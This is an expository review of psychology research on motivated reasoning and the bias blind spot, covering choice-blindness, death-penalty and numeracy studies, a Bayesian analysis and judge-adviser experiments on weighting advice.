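In a second experiment, Trouche and colleagues tested whether people simply do better when they see a problem for the second time. They asked 174 new participants for a quick, intuitive answer, then had them write an argument for it and reconsider, and only then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were a stranger's. Writing an argument did little to help people find their mistakes. On the problem later used for this trick, 17% of those with a wrong answer changed it, and so did 13% of those with a right one. Of the 86 people who did not notice that the argument was their own, 50 (58%) rejected it. They rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers, almost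 the same as in the first experiment.

The trick makes participants think both that the argument is someone else's and that they themselves gave a different answer. Trouche and colleagues believe the disagreement is what matters, because people check an argument carefully when they reject its conclusion and accept it with little scrutiny when they agree, whoever wrote it. A further experiment could test this by telling people that their own argument came from a stranger, without changing the answer credited to them. If Trouche and colleagues are right, most people would accept the argument.

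### The participants who noticed

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers had to exclude about half the participants (53% in the first and 46% in the second) because they said they had noticed the switch. Those people were better at the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

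Inattention doesn't easily explain why those participants rejected bad arguments much more often than good ones, since people clicking at random would reject both equally often. Many of those who claimed to have noticed may also have been mistaken. Only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem had been altered, and guessing among the five would be right 20% of the time. Even if everyone who claimed to have noticed would otherwise have accepted their own argument, 60 of the 234 people in the first experiment, about a quarter, would still have rejected theirs.

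People may also be less likely to notice a switch when they trust the experimenters. In three choice-blindness experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenters seemed less reliable. Some of Trouche's participants may therefore have missed the switch because they took the researchers' word for what they had answered. The exact rates could well differ in a more able or more suspicious group, and both experiments used logic problems with a single right answer.

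### The argumentative theory of reasoning

To explain why people are lax with the arguments they write and strict with those they read, Trouche and colleagues favour a theory that one of them, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, had developed with the anthropologist Dan Sperber. In *Why do humans reason* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people with arguments and to evaluate the arguments they make. On this view, improving one's own beliefs in private is a side benefit.

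Their argument starts from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that some speakers gain by misleading listeners. Listeners protect themselves by judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and by checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still persuade them with an argument, by starting from premises they accept and showing that it would be incoherent to accept those premises and reject the conclusion.

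A speaker benefits from finding points in favour of their own view and has little use for objections to it, while a listener benefits from telling good arguments from bad ones. Trouche and colleagues add that a weak opening argument is often sensible, because it saves effort and the listener will point out any flaws that matter.

The theory predicts what Trouche and colleagues found, but so does a simpler account, in which people look hard for faults only when a conclusion seems wrong to them. Trouche and colleagues note that their results resemble those of older "belief bias" experiments, in which people judged arguments they had not written. The claim about evolution adds a reason people might be like this, but these experiments don't test it. The participants also rejected more than 40% of their own good arguments, which is a high error rate for a system that supposedly evolved to judge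 arguments well. Mercier and Sperber could reply that a real speaker would have been able to respond to objections.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) also use the theory to predict that a speaker's standing will affect how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument, but not their verdict once they have made the effort. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which should convince a competent audience equally well if a scoundrel presents it. When they and their colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. This fits the view that Trouche's participants were reacting more to a conclusion they thought they disagreed with than to a stranger having written the argument.

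### Inconsistency in moral judgments

People also have trouble noticing when their own judgments conflict. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments in which representative UK samples reviewed judgments for consistency. In the first, 814 people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own, for both moral and non-moral judgments. The second, with 1,623 people, found the same and tested three explanations for the difference.

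One possible explanation was motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Psychologists have argued that people do this less when they have to justify their judgments to others, so the researchers varied whether participants had to do so. This accountability made no difference. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because accountability may not reduce motivated reasoning. In five preregistered studies, *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no consistent evidence that accountability reduces people's tendency to judge moral character in line with their own interests.

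The researchers also tested whether people put less effort into checking their own judgments than other people's. Participants did spend more time reviewing other people's judgments, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap. Time is a rough measure of effort, though, since someone can stare at their own answers for a minute without looking for faults.

The last explanation was that people have limited insight into others' reasoning. Someone who judges two similar cases differently may seem inconsistent but have a reason that an outsider cannot see. Luptakova and colleagues treated low confidence in one's assessments as a sign of limited insight, and found no support for this explanation. But people who don't know someone's reasons may still be confident that there are none, so the study hasn't ruled out the explanation. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence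 for any of the explanations.

People sometimes drop an inconsistency they failed to recognize. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference paper on repeated moral judgments, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then judged them all again. Their inconsistency score, which could range from 0 to 25, was the sum of the gaps between their answers to the paired cases.

| How people judged the cases the second time | First score | Second score |
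|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Each pair side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Side by side, after being asked if their first answers were consistent | 5.26 | 2.82 |

Seeing the cases together helped significantly, but also asking people about their consistency added only a small improvement that could be due to chance. People who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some reduced inconsistencies they had not acknowledged, and others did not reduce ones they had. According to the London School of Economics (2025), Luptakova's team sees its results as a reason to ask other people to scrutinize one's moral views instead of relying on more self-criticism.

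### Harder tests for unwelcome evidence

In the most famous experiment on uneven scrutiny, participants judged research that neither they nor an opponent had written. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 24 Stanford students who strongly favoured the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side's evidence was better overall.

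Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure and results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study on a scale from −8 to 8 for how well the research had been done, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern.

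The students also said how much each study had changed their minds, first after reading only its result and then after reading its methods, criticisms and replies to the criticisms. After reading only the result, both groups said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. When a study had found deterrence, for example, supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4. After reading the details, the groups moved apart. Over the two studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less. Students seem to have used the details to dismiss the finding they disliked.

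In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez found a similar double standard with medical news. They told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and had them put saliva on a paper strip that would supposedly change colour. According to a newspaper essay by Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Some people thought a colour change would mean they were ill, and others thought it would mean they were well. Those hoping for a change waited much longer before accepting the result.

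In another of their studies, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of mostly unfavorable information about him. Those who liked the student kept turning cards, looking for something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped. In both studies, people needed less evidence to accept a conclusion they wanted than one they didn't.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge asked 126 students in one study and 136 in another to rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action taken from real interest groups. They told the students to be objective and gave them four arguments for a policy and four against it, while a computer secretly recorded how long they spent on each. On average, students spent a second or two longer on the arguments they disagreed with, a difference that chance could explain. Students who knew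 a lot about politics and those with strong opinions spent 25–50% longer on those arguments.

In the second study, Taber and Lodge also asked students to write down their thoughts about some of the arguments. Students wrote more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and almost all their thoughts about the unwelcome ones were critical. So the students spent the extra time finding faults. When they could choose which arguments to read, politically knowledgeable students chose 70–75% from groups on their own side, even though the researchers had told them to be evenhanded about the issue. General appeals to be fair may do little, though more specific instructions, such as asking people to consider the opposite, may work better.

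### The Bayesian reply

Taber and Lodge concede that one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. People may have thought carefully about an issue before they came to the laboratory, and it can be reasonable to trust that thinking over a few paragraphs from an interest group. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand develop a version of this objection in *Bayesian or biased* (2020). They point out that evidence which threatens someone's politics usually also conflicts with their specific beliefs about the issue, and that people find evidence against their beliefs harder to accept even on subjects where politics plays no part.

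A calculation shows how far this reply holds. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim should be multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that half of all studies on the death penalty are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are flawed and reach it half the time by chance. Suppose also that a supporter is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder.

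- A sound study finds deterrence with probability 0.9, by the supporter's lights, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. If a study finds deterrence, the chance that it is sound is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%.
- If a study finds no deterrence, the chance that it is sound is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%.

An opponent who thinks there is a 10% chance that deterrence works gets the same figures with the studies reversed. So two people who reason perfectly, and don't care which answer is true, will each think that the other side's study is probably flawed. Lord and colleagues would have collected much the same ratings whether or not the students were biased.

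But the unwelcome study should still lower the supporter's confidence. Studies of this kind are right 75% of the time overall, so the finding is three times as likely if the death penalty doesn't deter as if it does. The supporter's credence should fall from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). The welcome study alone would raise it to 96%, and the two studies together would leave it at 90%.

A person makes a mistake if they use their prior belief twice, first to conclude that a study is probably flawed and again when they combine the study's result with that belief. If they give the study a 17% chance of being sound, they treat its result as hardly more informative than a coin toss, so it barely changes a belief they hold with 90% confidence.

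| The supporter's belief, starting at 90% | After the welcome study | After the unwelcome study | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the prior belief once, as Bayes' rule requires | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| Using the prior belief twice | 98% | 87% | 97% |

An opponent who made the same mistake would go from 10% to 3%. So even without motivated reasoning, the two would end up further apart after reading the same balanced evidence, as the students said they had.

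The Bayesian reply therefore justifies suspicion of surprising evidence, but not a refusal to learn from it. It also takes the starting belief for granted. If the supporter had been only 60% confident, the unwelcome study would have had a 44% chance of being sound instead of 17%. So people who are too sure of their opinions will be too hard on contrary evidence, even if they do everything else correctly.

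### What held up when others repeated the studies

Changes in belief might distinguish bias from good reasoning even if ratings of evidence don't. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than other people did, but still became considerably more convinced that they might get the disease. Someone who saw only their ratings would have concluded that the research hadn't persuaded them.

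The uneven ratings in the death penalty experiment have held up well in several replications by other researchers. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them in four studies, and Guess and Coppock found gaps of about the same size or larger when 118 people followed the original procedure online in 2014. The claim that balanced evidence polarizes people has held up less well. Lord and colleagues had only asked students how much they thought their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's views before and after they saw the evidence has found polarization. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao describe polarization as real but infrequent.

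Guess and Coppock argue that the original study's main flaw was the lack of a control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. In their version, they randomly varied how many studies people read on each side. People's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence whichever side they had started on. Guess and Coppock estimate that each study finding no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, while each study finding deterrence raised it by 0.11, an increase that could be due to chance. For liberals, each study finding deterrence raised belief by 0.30 points, and each study finding none lowered it by 0.18.

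Conservatives are more likely to support the death penalty, so both groups seem to have moved further on unwelcome evidence than on welcome evidence, as Bayes' rule predicts. Using one's prior belief twice would produce the opposite pattern. The estimates are imprecise, particularly for the 121 conservatives, and people near one end of a scale have less room to move towards it. In another experiment by Guess and Coppock, on the minimum wage, the two effects were closer in size. Videos against an increase lowered the minimum wage that Democrats favoured by $1.38, and videos for an increase raised it by $1.51.

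Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they compared students' attitudes before and after reading arguments. They think earlier attempts failed because the arguments were too dull to provoke people and a single question measured attitudes too crudely, so they used real political arguments and six questions. But the polarization appeared mainly among students who were knowledgeable, had strong views or had rated the arguments most unevenly. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

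### Designs that could separate bias from prior belief

A 2025 review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still lists as an open question how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning. Experiments commonly describe the same research as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same information to either a person's own party or the other one. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin and colleagues argue that both methods change other influences on reasoning besides motivation. Even Ditto and Lopez's paper strip experiment has this problem, because most healthy people have good reason to expect a healthy result, and a mistaken diagnosis of a dangerous condition is worth checking for.

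A better experiment would record people's beliefs beforehand, give them evidence whose reliability they know, and compare their new beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. Tappin and colleagues did this with 501 Americans in the first of two studies. Participants judged how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. After each judgement they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that the word would be correct two times in three. They later judged all the statements again.

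Someone who had given a statement a 60% chance of being true should raise that to 75% after "TRUE" and lower it to about 43% after "FALSE", whichever party the news favours. Politically biased people would change their estimate too much after news that suits their party, or too little after news that doesn't. Tappin and colleagues used the test mainly to find out whether people who think more analytically are more biased in this way, and found little evidence that they are.

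Because the experimenter tells participants how reliable the evidence is, they can't dispute its reliability. But real disagreements are mostly about whether the other side's evidence is any good. An experiment could let participants judge reliability for themselves and still rule out prior belief as an explanation by making welcome and unwelcome news equally surprising. The experimenter would ask each person for a figure, such as the change in the murder rate under some president, that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may be truthful or lying would then say that the real figure is higher or lower.

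By the person's own estimate, a truthful source and a liar are each equally likely to send either message, so neither message should change how much the person trusts the source. If people still thought the source more honest when its message suited their party, their prior beliefs about the figure could not explain it.

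## Studies of whether intelligence narrows the gap

Intelligent people are usually better at finding faults in arguments, so they might doubt themselves and others more evenly. But they could also use that skill mainly on arguments they dislike. Researchers have tested people's intelligence, then checked whether more intelligent people have a smaller blind spot or treat welcome and unwelcome evidence more alike.

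### Ability and the bias blind spot

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, asked people to rate themselves and others on classic reasoning errors, such as judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. Most surveys on the blind spot have asked about social biases, such as favouring one's own group. The researchers compared the gap between the two ratings with several measures of ability and thinking style, including self-reported scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. People with higher scores had larger blind spots. Participants also tried some of the classic problems, and neither ability nor the size of a person's blind spot generally predicted who would avoid the errors.

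The New Yorker reported this work under the headline "Why smart people are stupid" and told readers that intelligent people are more prone to bias. A comment in an online discussion, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues instead describe the blind spot as an exception, because most earlier research found intelligent people less prone to biases or about equally prone.

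Scopelliti and colleagues found that people's blind-spot scores were unrelated to their self-reported verbal SAT scores and slightly lower among those who reported higher maths scores. This disagrees with West's findings, perhaps because West asked about reasoning errors and Scopelliti asked mostly about social biases.

Mandel and colleagues tested this by giving Scopelliti's items to the 653 people in their first experiment. They measured ability with eight reasoning problems because people may misremember or inflate their exam scores. Those who solved more problems had larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Because both teams used the same items, the type of bias can't explain why their results disagree. The ability measure or the choice of participants might. The correlation was again 0.20 in Mandel's second experiment, which mostly covered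 reasoning errors.

A correlation of 0.20 is small, with ability accounting for about 4% of the variation in people's blind spots. In the first experiment, people who solved two more of the eight problems had a gap only about 0.16 points wider on average, on a seven-point scale.

The two experiments agree less than those matching figures suggest. One person can have a larger blind spot than another by thinking better of themselves or worse of other people. Mandel and colleagues calculated the correlations for people's ratings of themselves and of others, and did the same for actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other views and evidence against one's own.

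| | With rating of own bias | With rating of others' bias | With blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, first experiment | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ability, second experiment | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Open-mindedness, first experiment | −0.22 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Open-mindedness, second experiment | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In the first experiment, more able participants rated themselves as less biased than less able participants rated themselves, but the two groups rated others about the same. In the second, the groups rated themselves about the same, but the more able participants rated others as more biased. The experiments used different biases and asked the questions in a different order, so it isn't clear why the results differed. More able participants may have understood the descriptions of the biases better and so been readier to believe that most people have them, but that wouldn't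 explain why they didn't also rate others as more biased in the first experiment.

### Whether able people are right to see a larger gap

A larger gap would be accurate if able people really are less biased than average and know it. In that case, they should rate themselves as less prone to the biases that ability reduces. They would have no reason to rate the average person differently, because the average person is the same whoever does the rating.

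Mandel's second experiment included tasks that measured six biases directly. Able people were less affected by anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable). They did no better on the halo effect, the self-serving bias or the conjunction fallacy (thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone). So on half the tasks, able people had an advantage that they could have known about.

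The more able participants don't seem to have known about any advantage they had in avoiding bias. In that experiment, ability was unrelated to how biased people thought they were, and the gap was larger among the more able only because they rated others more harshly. Those harsher ratings might have been more accurate, since all six biases did affect the participants, but nobody can convert a 5 on a seven-point scale into an amount of anchoring, so we can't say whose ratings were closest. In the first experiment, the more able participants did rate themselves as less biased, as they would if they knew themselves well, but that experiment had no tasks to show whether they were right.

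### Myside bias and intelligence

In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak (2013) reviewed research on whether intelligent people show less myside bias and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was much more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and asked if the United States should ban it. They asked other students whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with high SAT scores favoured their own country's car about as much as those with low scores did.

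Some of these students may have felt less entitled to tell Germany what to do, so part of the difference may not be bias. Much of this research also used university students, who vary less in ability than the general public, and this makes any effect of ability harder to detect. Even so, able people do better on tests of belief bias, which use logic problems with right answers. In the car problem, by contrast, nobody tells students to ignore which country they come from. Intelligent people may be good at setting their opinions aside when a task plainly requires it, but no more likely than anyone else to notice for themselves that they should.

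### Motivated numeracy

Some researchers have gone further and argued that ability makes partisan bias worse. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, who showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they meant. The problem is hard because people have to compare proportions instead of raw numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a paper from 2024, gives this version of it:

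| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share with rising crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures favour gun control. Most people don't work out the last column. They notice that 223 is much more than 75, or more than 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime.

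Kahan and colleagues asked some participants about a ban on carrying concealed handguns and others about a skin cream, using the same numbers for both. They also varied which conclusion the numbers supported by swapping the column headings. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. More numerate people did much better on the skin cream version, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth got it right. In the gun version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did, and numeracy seemed to help mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The next table shows how much more likely the study's model estimates someone who scored seven on the numeracy test was to solve the problem than someone who scored three.

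| What the figures showed | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| The ban increased crime | 21 points (±16) | 11 points (±20) |
| The ban decreased crime | 3 points (±16) | 32 points (±20) |

As a result, the gap was wider among more numerate people. Highly numerate people whose side the figures favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the figures didn't favour. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

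Kahan and colleagues explain this with a theory they call identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about gun laws has practically no effect on crime, but an unpopular opinion can lose them friends. So people have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right. They accept a quick answer that suits their side but look harder at one that doesn't, and then the numerate ones can find the mistake.

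The evidence was weaker than the theory's fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so it may have been as small as 4. The model also estimated that someone with average politics and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to solve the problem when the figures showed the ban increased crime than when they showed it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues think many participants, of differing politics, expected a ban to fail. If expectations affect answers like this, numerate people might be relying more heavily on their existing beliefs about guns, and not on party loyalty.

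### Attempts to repeat the numeracy finding

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts by other researchers to find the same pattern. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. The mixed ones include a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), although *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) counts a preregistered replication as a failure to find the pattern. The 2022 paper is itself among the six failures. Its 1,114 participants judged similar tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every subject, so there was no partisan bias for ability to increase.

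Kahan and Peters responded to the early failures to replicate the effect by arguing that small convenience samples don't represent ordinary Americans well enough for it to appear. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questions whether one of the studies was a convincing replication, since its main purpose was to test a way of reducing bias.

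Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American public, after checking with a member of Kahan's team that it was representative enough. Each participant took a nine-question numeracy test and judged a table that presented Kahan's numbers as data on one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

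People showed a partisan bias, being 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and each unit on the numeracy measure added about as much when the answer was welcome (11.1 points) as when it was unwelcome (11.0). On gun control, the subject Kahan had studied, the partisan gap was smaller among more numerate people. It was 19 points among those below the median in numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although chance could explain that difference.

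This is much better evidence than the original experiment. It suggests that numerate people make fewer mistakes about political data, but that their mistakes favor their own side about as much as other people's do. Stagnaro's participants also recorded their position on the subject beforehand, and the partisan gap hardly shrank after the researchers allowed for those positions. So some bias seems to come from politics, even if ability doesn't change it.

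### What happens when people think for longer

Numerate people differ from others in many ways besides how hard they think, including what they know. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) therefore varied how much participants could think, instead of comparing people of different abilities.

Bago and colleagues asked Americans to rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three arguments for human-caused climate change and three against. Some participants had no time limit. The others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a grid while they read. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 1,000 and 1,270 people, and also asked participants for their party and whether they believed that humans cause climate change. Most Republicans in the samples believed this, so participants' beliefs often could not be inferred from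 their party.

The effect of more time to think depended on whether people believed in climate change, not on their party. If people used reasoning to defend their party, more time should have pushed Republicans towards the arguments against climate change and Democrats away from them. Instead, with more time, people who believed in climate change agreed with those arguments about 8 points less, and people who didn't believe in it agreed with them 10 to 13 points more. Among Republicans, those who accepted climate change agreed about 6 points less, and those who rejected it agreed about 14 points more.

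More time made no clear difference to how people rated the arguments for climate change, probably because they had heard most of these arguments before and already knew what they thought. In a further survey of 4,733 people, Bago and colleagues found that participants knew these arguments better, and that extra time strengthened the effect of prior belief most for unfamiliar arguments.

Bago and colleagues think people were probably trying to be accurate. As the Bayesian calculation on the death penalty showed, it can be reasonable to judge an argument partly by whether it fits what one already believes. But the researchers concede that people who wanted to defend their beliefs would have given the same ratings. They also set the time limit at 28 seconds because people took roughly that long to read an argument, so many in the hurried group may not have finished reading. Some of the difference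 attributed to thinking may therefore have come from reading the whole argument.

SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), the summary of a June 2025 conference talk, describes plans to repeat the experiment with a less biased sample, then add a version that also manipulates people's motives. The added version is more useful because it could help separate people who are defending a belief from people who are using it sensibly.

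### Open-mindedness is not the same as intelligence

Intelligence tests measure how well people solve problems when told to. Researchers measure actively open-minded thinking with a questionnaire about how people should treat evidence. On Mandel's version, people rated their agreement with statements such as "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with one's established beliefs", and disagreeing with that one raised their score. Among Mandel's first 653 participants, intelligence and actively open-minded thinking had a correlation of 0.37, and each predicted the size of a person's blind spot even after allowing for the other.

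In both of Mandel's experiments, open-minded people had slightly larger blind spots than other people, and West had found the same. They weren't much less biased on the tasks either. Of the six biases, only outcome bias was weaker among people with higher open-mindedness scores, while three were weaker among people with higher ability.

This may be partly because the questionnaire measures what people approve of, not what they do. People who think it important to consider contrary evidence will probably believe they do so, and may also notice when others don't. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin made a similar point about politics in 2016, reporting that liberals and conservatives with high open-mindedness scores disagreed about climate change more than those with low scores. But Bago's objection applies to their survey too. People who think more carefully may differ more because they rely more on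 their prior beliefs, which differ.

Earlier studies have linked higher scores on the questionnaire to more accurate judgments, including in forecasting. But people who are more accurate than average can still exaggerate how much more accurate they are.

### Knowledge of biases as ammunition

In his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, gave a reason to expect knowledge to worsen the asymmetry. He once told his mother that experts are right much less often than their confidence suggests, then hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She was delighted with the finding and said she would use it all the time.

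Yudkowsky argues that anyone who learns about biases acquires objections that work against almost any claim. An expert may be overconfident, a study may have come from a motivated researcher, and an opponent may have looked only for confirming evidence. If people raise these objections mainly against conclusions they dislike, learning more of them makes their doubt more lopsided. An ignorant person at least has to accept some unwelcome arguments because they can't think of a reply. He thinks this is one of the main ways clever people end up with foolish beliefs.

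He relied on Taber and Lodge's experiments, in which students who knew a lot about politics spent longer attacking unwelcome arguments. That supports him on political knowledge, but the experiments did not measure knowledge of biases. Kahan's later experiment looked like stronger support, because numerate people seemed to use their skill only when it helped their side. Stagnaro's larger study did not find this, so the case that people use their ability to defend their own side is now weak.

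There is little evidence on whether knowledge of biases, as distinct from intelligence, narrows the gap. The Hong Kong students taking a course on biases in judgment had about as large a blind spot as the Stanford class of 2002, so the course doesn't seem to have reduced or increased it. Senior ecologists claimed to know more about biases than junior ones and showed a gap twice as large, but they also differ from their juniors in age, status and how many papers they have to defend. However, Scopelliti's participants made about 30% fewer errors after reading about one bias, so knowledge can help people with their own judgments.

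None of these studies tested what Yudkowsky described. Researchers would have to teach a random half of their participants about biases, then ask everyone to criticise equally good arguments for and against their own views. The taught group would probably find more faults, and if Yudkowsky is right, most of the extra faults would be in the arguments they disagreed with.

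## Experiments on weighing another person's estimate against one's own

Nobody knows exactly how far a good argument about gun control should move someone, so experiments on arguments rarely show how large a mistake people are making. The mistake is easier to measure with numerical estimates. If two people estimate the distance between two cities, and we know how accurate each of them usually is, we can work out how far each should move towards the other's answer and compare that with how far they actually move.

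### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of this research uses a design that psychologists call the judge-adviser system. The "judge" estimates a quantity, such as the number of coins in a jar, and revises the estimate after seeing one from an "adviser", who is usually an earlier participant. Judges often earn a reward for accuracy.

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward someone else's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first says 400 km, sees an estimate of 600 km and settles on 450 km has moved 50 of the 200 km, so the weight is 0.25. A few people move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative. Researchers usually change these negative values to 0, which makes people look slightly more receptive to advice than they are, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.

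### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose again that the two people's errors are independent and average zero. Let A be the variance of one's own errors, which here is the average squared error, and let B be the variance of the adviser's. Someone who moves a fraction w of the way to the advice ends up with an error of (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the adviser's. Because the errors are independent, the average squared error of the final estimate is

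(1 − w)²A + w²B

This is lowest when its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when wB = (1 − w)A. The best weight is therefore

w = A / (A + B)

or one's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Any other weight adds (A + B) times the square of its distance from the best one, so small departures cost very little and large ones cost a lot.

Two cases show how much this matters. In both, the judge's own error variance is 1, and "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error.

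- **An equally good adviser (B = 1).** The best weight is 0.5, which cuts the typical error from 1 to 0.71. A judge who moves only 0.36 of the way has an average squared error of 0.64² + 0.36², or 0.54, and a typical error of 0.73. That is about 4% worse than the best possible, so this judge still gets most of the benefit of the advice.
- **A better adviser (B = 0.5).** The best weight is 0.67, and the typical error is then 0.58. With a weight of 0.36, it is 0.69, or about 19% worse. The judge could have had a typical error of 0.71 by copying the adviser's answer, so their own estimate has added almost nothing.

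In practice people often make similar mistakes, because they have read the same newspapers or had the same training. If C is the covariance of the two people's errors, the best weight becomes (A − C) / (A + B − 2C). The next table repeats both cases with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors.

| Adviser | Correlation of errors | Best weight | Typical error at best weight | Typical error at 0.36 | Extra error |
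|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Equally good | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Half the error variance | 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 19% |
| Half the error variance | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 16% |

If the adviser is as accurate as the judge, correlation between their errors leaves the best weight on the advice at one half. It also makes the advice less useful, so giving it too little weight adds less error. If the adviser is more accurate, correlation raises the best weight, because the judge's own estimate then contains little information that the adviser's lacks. Once the correlation reaches 0.71, the judge should adopt the advice outright. Having read the same reports as someone is therefore a poor reason to discount their estimate if they usually interpret such reports better.

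The calculation covers only numerical estimates, and philosophers dispute whether people should give equal weight to the views of equally reliable people in general.

### How far people move

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The main influence was what the experimenters told them about the adviser. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and how individualistic a country's culture is made no detectable difference, although few of the studies included children or people over 65.

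A weight of 37% on the advice would be right if the adviser's typical error were about 30% larger than the judge's, which can't be true on average when both come from the same group. A weight of 48% would be right if the adviser were very slightly worse than the judge, but these judges had reason to think the adviser was an expert. But Bailey and colleagues could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so we can't tell from the averages how much accuracy people lost. The true weights may also be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that studies finding low weights were less likely to be published.

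People discount advice on some kinds of question but not others. When they knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on more subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of share prices.

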